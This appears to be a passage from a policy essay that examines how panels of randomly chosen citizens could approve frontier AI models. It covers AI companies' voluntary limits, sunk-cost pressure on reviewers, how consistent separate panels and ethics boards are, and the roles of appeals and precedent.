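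On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the company's steps voluntary and unilateral, and proposes legislation that would include speed limits. Without such a law, Anthropic can reverse its steps at any time.

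### OpenAI's exception for rivals

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did the same, OpenAI made its limits depend on what its rivals did. Its revised Preparedness Framework replaced four risk ratings with two capability levels, "high" and "critical", and dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracked. OpenAI still promised not to release a model at the "high" level without safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. But it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

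Critics saw this as permission to follow the least careful company. OpenAI answered that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company had also stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned versions of its models and left this off its list of changes.

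### What became of the French proposals

A limit that citizens wrote and Parliament enacted would bind every domestic developer, which would remove part of the companies' case for loosening limits. Foreign rivals could still ignore it, and test results would be just as ambiguous. If nobody could build the required safeguards, the government would have to choose between stopping development and changing the law.

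Citizens' proposals can be rejected when only a politician's promise backs them. In April 2019 President Macron promised that the proposals of France's citizens' climate convention would go "without filter" to Parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The members gave him 149 proposals in June 2020. He rejected three within days, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends, and accepted the other 146.

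In spring 2021, while Parliament was considering the main climate bill, the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted about a tenth of the proposals unchanged and over a third in altered form, and had rejected about half. Ministers claimed a much better record, partly because they counted measures they had adopted only in part. When the members met again that February to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. Neither Reporterre nor the members were neutral, but the details support their complaint.

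Several of the altered proposals were numerical limits. The members wanted to ban domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the law set the threshold at two and a half hours. They wanted an extra tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kilograms, but the government started it at 1,800. Similarly, a minister could raise the limit for Osprey from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 and still claim to have adopted the panel's idea.

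France's citizens' climate convention had no power of its own, and Macron could not bind Parliament. The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board could also only make recommendations, but it did much better because Harvard had to wait for the city's decision and so needed one. In France, delay left airlines and carmakers free to carry on as before. A law could copy Cambridge by barring the release of frontier models above a certain size until a citizens' limit was in force.

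### The pressure of a finished model

A panel that approves each model has no advance limit for anyone to rewrite, but it usually decides after the company has paid for training. Suppose a model called Osprey would bring the public benefits worth $600 million, cause expected harm worth $300 million and cost $500 million to train. Building it would be a net loss of $200 million, so nobody should build it. Once Osprey is trained, the $500 million is spent whatever the panel decides, and releasing the model would bring a net benefit of $300 million. A sensible panel would therefore approve it, even though it should have refused the model before training.

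Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain may announce that it won't protect them. But builders know that once enough people live there, the government will build dams, so they go ahead. Osprey's developer could reason similarly about a panel that hears its case only after training.

People also tend to give past spending more weight than it deserves. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether a company should spend $1 million on a new aircraft when a rival was already selling a better one. Of those told that the company had spent $10 million and done 90% of the work, 41 of 48 said yes, compared with 10 of 60 who were told it had not begun. Panel members would not have spent the money on Osprey themselves, but Christopher Olivola's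 *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (2018) found that other people's spending can also sway decisions.

Voters can refuse a project even after it is built. In November 1978 Austrians voted against starting up a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. About 50.5% voted no, a majority of about 30,000 votes. The result was partly due to politics, because Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no.

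Companies can also resist the pressure. Anthropic announced its pause on general releases 11 days after it began selling shares to the public. The sale raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Making a limit slow to loosen

A limit set before the developer pays for training deals with this pressure better. But once Osprey fails, the developer, with $500 million at stake, has a strong reason to ask for a looser limit, and ministers may want to help. The American constitution addresses a similar temptation by delaying any change Congress makes to its members' pay until after the next election to the House of Representatives.

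A law could likewise apply a looser limit only to models whose training began after the change. Lobbying for a looser limit would then not help Osprey, although its developer might still lobby on behalf of its next model. Stricter limits could apply immediately, since delaying them would leave a known danger in place. Parliament could repeal the arrangement, but it would have to do so openly.

The drawback is that overly cautious mistakes would last longer. If the panel's limit wrongly blocked Osprey, the developer would have to train a new model under the corrected limit. By METR's estimate, after a six-month wait the best models could handle tasks about three times as long as Osprey could, so the developer would have lost most of what it spent on Osprey.

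## Would successive panels treat like cases alike?

Suppose a panel refuses to approve a model called Osprey in March. In June, a panel of forty different citizens approves Heron, which has the same test scores, safeguards and kind of customers. The only explanation for the different decisions is that the lottery picked different people, yet Osprey's developer has lost most of what it spent on the model.

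Rotating the members makes a panel harder for a company to influence. Members who serve once aren't trying to keep their seats, and a company can't spend years cultivating people whose names it learns a few weeks before the hearing. But when members leave, the next panel loses their understanding of the decision. A permanent commission of five would probably be more consistent, but a company would find it much easier to win over.

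### How much depends on the draw

Suppose that 55% of the public would approve Osprey after hearing the evidence, and that organisers draw 50 people at random. On average 27.5 of them would approve, but the number varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 3.5, so panels with 25 or fewer supporters are common. If approval takes 26 votes, the binomial formula gives a 71.6% chance of approval. Two panels disagree when one approves and the other refuses, and the chance of that is

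2 × 0.716 × 0.284 ≈ 0.41.

Two panels would therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model about two times in five. If each had 150 members, they would do so about one time in five. The table gives the chance of disagreement for other cases.

| Share of the public who would approve | Two panels of 50 | Two panels of 150 | Two panels of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 49% | 45% | 32% |
| 55% | 41% | 22% | 3% |
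| 60% | 18% | 2% | almost never |
| 65% | 4% | almost never | almost never |

When the public divides 52 to 48, neither approval nor refusal goes badly against public opinion, so inconsistent verdicts are unfair to the developer but do the public little harm. Repeated submissions are more worrying. If only 45% of the public would approve Osprey, a panel of 50 would approve it about 20% of the time. A developer that made a small change after each refusal and went to a new panel would have a 35% chance of approval within two attempts and 48% within three. The simplest defence is to send a resubmitted model back to the panel that refused it.

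If one panel sets criteria in advance, rival companies get equal treatment, but the result still depends on who is drawn for the panel, and an unlucky draw affects every model. Suppose companies bring 20 models in a year, and 55% of the public would approve each of them. With a new panel for each model, about 14 would pass and six would fail because of who was drawn for each panel, not because of any difference between the models. A single panel writing one rule for all 20 would have a 72% chance of passing them all and a 28% chance of blocking them all.

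These figures assume that members don't influence one another, but in any panel that deliberates, they do. Evidence from real groups is therefore more useful, and there is a lot of it from ethics boards.

### One study, many ethics boards

*Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues, 2003) compared how 31 review boards handled the same genetic study of cystic fibrosis. At the time, each American hospital's board reviewed shared studies separately. The boards rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it the quick review meant for low-risk research, and 24 reviewed it in full. They required between one and four consent forms, and ten did not require children's agreement.

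In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Lee Green and colleagues describe seeking approval for one study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

Boards don't always differ this much. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013), 12 of 14 boards gave expedited review to a study of quality improvement. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* attributes much of the variation to poorly harmonised national laws. Differences in law can't be the main explanation in the United States, where the boards applied the same federal regulations.

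The American rule that now sends most shared studies to a single board has ended visible disagreement between boards, but that doesn't show that the board in charge decides as most of the others would have. A citizen panel would have the same problem, because normally only one panel would hear Osprey's case and nobody would know how easily another might have decided differently.

England's Health Research Authority checks whether research ethics committees are consistent by sending one real application to as many as twenty of them and comparing their minutes. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed two of these exercises and a trial that its researchers had taken to 12 committees without disclosing the comparison. The last column below shows the share of all possible pairs of committees that reached different verdicts.

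| Study | Committees | Verdicts | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51% |
| Boxes for babies who sleep beside a parent | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 39% |
| Feeding premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 41% |

A provisional opinion means that the committee wants changes or answers before it decides. In the first two exercises the committees knew they were being compared and could not question the researchers, so some of the refusals might have become approvals in a real review. The trial with premature babies was much closer to an ordinary review. Ten of the 12 committees asked for written answers, and eight of those then approved it. The three that refused all objected to the opt-out design, which enrolled babies unless their parents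 declined. Correspondence had settled the practical complaints but not this disagreement about values. A citizen panel would spend most of its time on disagreements of that kind.

The committees differed even more in what they asked about. They raised 130 different points about the herbal medicine study, but only eight came up in more than half of the committees. Those eight made up 23% of a committee's points on average, and the equivalent figures for the other two studies were 35% and 32%. A developer might therefore find that one panel wanted identity checks for Osprey's users and the next wanted an outside audit, even if both eventually said yes.

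### Agreement on ranking, disagreement on numbers

Ethics committees are made up mostly of professionals. The best evidence on ordinary citizens comes from research on punitive damages, the extra money an American jury can order a company to pay as punishment. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) asked 899 people eligible for jury service to judge cases in which a product had injured somebody. People rated how outrageous the company's conduct was and how severely it should be punished, on scales with a top and a bottom, and also named a sum in dollars. The researchers then combined the answers by computer into simulated juries, including all-rich, all-poor, all-male and all-female ones.

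The juries ranked the cases in much the same order whatever their make-up, but the sums they awarded were erratic. Exxon paid for the research while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, though the researchers say Exxon bears no responsibility for the conclusions.

*The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a group that rates a company's misconduct at four out of six and might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. People agree about how bad the conduct was, but they have no shared idea of how much punishment a million dollars is. Psychologists call this scaling without a modulus, that is, without a reference point that fixes what the numbers mean.

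In a later experiment, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (*Deliberating about Dollars*, 2000) found that deliberation made the sums less predictable. About 3,000 people gave their own judgments and then deliberated in groups of six. In 27% of cases the group awarded at least as much as its most severe member had wanted beforehand. One group whose members had started between $200,000 and $10 million agreed on $50 million. On the scale with a top and a bottom, deliberation pushed groups further in the direction they already leaned, whether towards leniency or severity. A lopsided vote on Osprey would therefore be weak evidence that the next panel would agree, because two panels that began 27 to 23 in opposite directions could both finish with large majorities on opposite sides.

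A yearly limit such as one in 100,000 is much more like a sum in dollars than a rating out of six. Members might all agree that a mass killing is worse than a dam failure and still want limits a thousand times apart, since few people have a feel for the difference between one in 100,000 and one in 100 million. Punishment and risk are different subjects, so the effect may not be equally strong, but it is a reason to be careful about asking forty people to settle on a number through discussion.

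Sunstein and colleagues suggested asking juries to rank a new case among a fixed set of familiar ones, then converting the rank into dollars with a formula based on the views of the whole population. A panel could similarly say whether AI should face a stricter or looser limit than reactors, chemical plants and rocket launches, which already have limits. Whoever chose the examples would influence the answer, so every panel would need the same list.

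Using the median of a secret ballot would also make panels more consistent. Suppose about two-thirds of people's preferred limits fall within a factor of ten of the public's median, and the spread is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The median of 50 randomly chosen people would then be within a factor of 1.5 of the public's about two times in three. This is far steadier than the juries' awards, but it gives up some of the benefit of reaching a number together.

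### Citizens' juries on the same question

Organisers have occasionally put the same question to several citizens' juries. In February 2019, two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days on whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report that both juries had the same facilitators, materials and presentations. In four scenarios, jurors chose between a system that fully explained its decisions but was less accurate than a human expert, one that partly explained them and was as accurate as an expert, and one that gave no explanation but was more accurate than an expert.

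The juries voted alike on three of the scenarios. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose system C for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching kidneys to patients. The juries differed on using AI to recruit staff. Jurors in Manchester gave each system six votes, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B.

If jurors had voted independently, chance would produce a gap that large between the two cities in only about 2% of comparisons, although testing four scenarios gave four opportunities for one to appear. Something that happened during the two juries' sessions may have widened the gap. The juries agreed where nearly all jurors leaned the same way, as the sampling calculation would predict, so panels would probably be consistent about models that are clearly dangerous or clearly harmless.

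Having panels write principles instead of judging cases doesn't solve the problem. Roberts and Escobar (2015), in *Involving communities in deliberation*, compared three Scottish juries that each spent two days choosing the principles that should govern decisions about onshore wind farms. Aberfeldy, with 18 jurors, already had a wind farm nearby. Helensburgh, with 14, had a proposal for one, and Coldstream, with 15, had neither.

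Each of the three juries agreed on a set of principles, and most of these fell under the same six themes, including the evidence needed, the limits to development and who should benefit. The principles under those themes were similar in Coldstream and Aberfeldy but distinctive in Helensburgh. Two panels could likewise agree that a risk limit should take account of a model's benefits, but write rules that allow different models.

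The mix of jurors mattered a lot. Recruitment problems left one jury with few members who initially favoured wind farms. It questioned the witnesses unevenly and hardened against wind farms, while the two more diverse juries moved towards moderate views. Roberts and Escobar also say that the quality of deliberation improved from one jury to the next as the organisers gained experience, and that a third day would have made a considerable difference. Some of the variation between panels may therefore come from how they are organised, and practice, substitute members and more time could reduce it. But the three places also had different experiences of wind farms, so the study can't separate the effects of chance from those of location.

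### Helping new members remember

NICE's Citizens Council kept some experienced members by replacing only about a third each year. Staggering terms this way also makes sudden reversals less likely, though decisions can still drift over time. If a panel of 50 replaces a quarter of its members before each case, and those who stay keep their opinions, two successive panels would disagree about a model with 55% support 19% of the time instead of 41%. After four such changes, nobody from the original panel is left, and the chance that the current panel would disagree with the original is back to 41%.

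A group that stays together may be fairly consistent. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened the same online juries under new pseudonyms, so that members did not realise they had already met, and gave them similar cases. The juries were as consistent as individuals. But keeping a panel together has the same drawbacks as making it full-time.

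New members could also read their predecessors' reasons, if those reasons explain the vote. Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the English minutes why similar discussions had ended in different verdicts, even though the committees followed a common template. Citizens might find it even harder to explain their verdicts, because 26 people can approve Osprey for several different reasons, and a statement they would all sign may be too vague to guide anybody. The panel could instead publish how many members relied on each reason.

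Panels would have to keep some reasons secret because publishing them would help an attacker. *Ethics Outside the Box*, an article on a Harvard Medical School website, suggests that ethics boards could publish a decision after the study ends, or publish only their approvals, though it concedes the second option might undermine transparency. If panels published only their approvals of frontier models, developers would have to guess what a panel refuses, as clinics do with the HFEA's list.

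Hospitals have begun to turn the scattered minutes of ethics boards into records that new members can use. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* describes a "decision bank" at Sunnybrook, a hospital in Toronto, which sorts its ethics board's past decisions by issue. In *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent*, Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021) piloted ways of summarising decisions for American boards. One of them, Holly Fernandez Lynch, told Relias Media that she hoped institutions would eventually share the summaries with each other. In England and Wales, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which advises on using medical records without consent, has also adopted case summaries. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends that ethics boards do the same, so that a change of members affects decisions less. Studies that measure whether any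 of this makes decisions more consistent are hard to find.

A digest would also help people who see only one case. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) argued that people judge a case by comparing it with others of the same kind, and so can produce a pattern of decisions that they would reject if they saw it whole. A panel hearing about a biology model would naturally compare it with other biology models. If the digest also included hacking models, members might notice that they were about to treat one danger far more strictly than earlier panels had treated another.

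Somebody has to write the digest and choose which earlier cases to show the panel. A permanent secretariat could do it, but its staff would soon know more about the panel's history than any member. A company that couldn't influence forty panel members might then try to influence a dozen staff. The law could limit the staff's power by letting both the developer and somebody paid to argue against release add earlier cases that the staff had left out. But the staff would still draft most of the documents, and tired members tend to accept a competent draft.

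### Second panels and appeals

Larger panels are the most direct way to reduce differences caused by random selection. Moving from 50 members to 150 roughly halves the disagreement between panels over a model with 55% public support, but it triples the number of people to recruit and pay, and makes it harder for each member to speak.

Splitting a large group into several smaller ones shows organisers whether separate groups reach the same decision. German "planning cells", which Peter Dienel developed in the early 1970s, have about 25 citizens each. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) describes a series of four-day cells that run at the same time. newDemocracy's *Planning Cells with Hans-Liudger Dienel* explains that members work in small groups without facilitators, a choice meant to protect the process from bad facilitators. If several cells hear the same evidence and agree, the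 loudest member of any one cell probably had little influence on the result. If they disagree, the public at least learns that the case was close.

A law would have to say what happens when two panels disagree. If Osprey needed approval from two separate panels of 50, it would pass only 4% of the time with 45% support, instead of 20% with one panel, and 51% of the time with 55% support, instead of 72%. Requiring both approvals makes the system stricter as well as more consistent, and citizens should choose that strictness deliberately. Adding the two panels' votes together would avoid the shift, but a single vote of 100 people would still go against a 55% majority nearly one time in five. Either way, reviewing all of 2026's launches would take about eight panels at once instead of four.

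An appeal body could correct a decision that was badly out of line. In a survey that the National Academies describe, only about half of American ethics boards let researchers appeal. If an appeal simply meant a hearing before a new panel, refused developers would get a second chance at approval, and nobody would be present to appeal against an approval. An appeal body should therefore decide only whether the panel treated Osprey differently from a similar model without explaining why. Judges and former panel members could do that without voting again on how much risk is acceptable. Members of the public would need the right to appeal too, though companies with large legal budgets would use the process most often.

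### Should an old decision bind a new panel?

If past decisions were binding, developers could plan around them and trust that their rivals would be treated the same way. But a binding precedent would also make later panels follow a decision that depended partly on who was drawn for the first one. The first panel to consider a model with 55% support has a 28% chance of refusing it, and if it did, every later panel would have to refuse similar models. Forty people who served two years ago also have no obvious right to overrule forty people serving now, who have seen newer models and evidence.

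Requiring a two-thirds vote for a new panel to overturn a precedent comes close to making the precedent permanent. If 55% of the public wanted to reverse an old refusal, a panel of 50 would reach the necessary 34 votes about 4% of the time. Even with 65% of the public in favour, it would reach them only about 40% of the time.

In 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it was bound by its own earlier decisions. In 1966 its judges announced that they would depart from those decisions when it seemed right to do so, because following precedent too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the law's development. They have used this power sparingly. The judges were full-time lawyers who had read the earlier cases and expected to decide later ones, so they had reasons for restraint that a citizen serving for five weeks would not have.

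A duty to explain departures from precedent suits citizens better. The panel hearing Heron's case would first see how earlier panels had decided on similar models. To decide differently, a majority would have to say that Heron is relevantly different from those models or that the earlier panel was wrong. *Ethics Outside the Box* similarly argues that precedent wouldn't freeze a system of ethics boards if a board could explain a justified departure. The duty would add perhaps a day to each hearing. A lazy panel could satisfy it with a stock explanation, but an appeal body could catch that. Precedents should also lapse after a year or so, because models improve too quickly for older comparisons to mean much.

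A panel that follows its past decisions comes close to setting criteria in advance. Heron's developer could build the model to meet the conditions in the published reasons for the Osprey decision, and staff could check most of those conditions without a hearing.

But criteria developed from cases cover only the questions that came up, so they would probably not include a limit on total risk. A later panel could still notice that Heron is different and refuse it, which an official applying a threshold could not do. To make better use of that power, the panel could spend a week each year turning the digest into written criteria, dropping whatever current members no longer accept, and then hold hearings only on models that the criteria don't settle.
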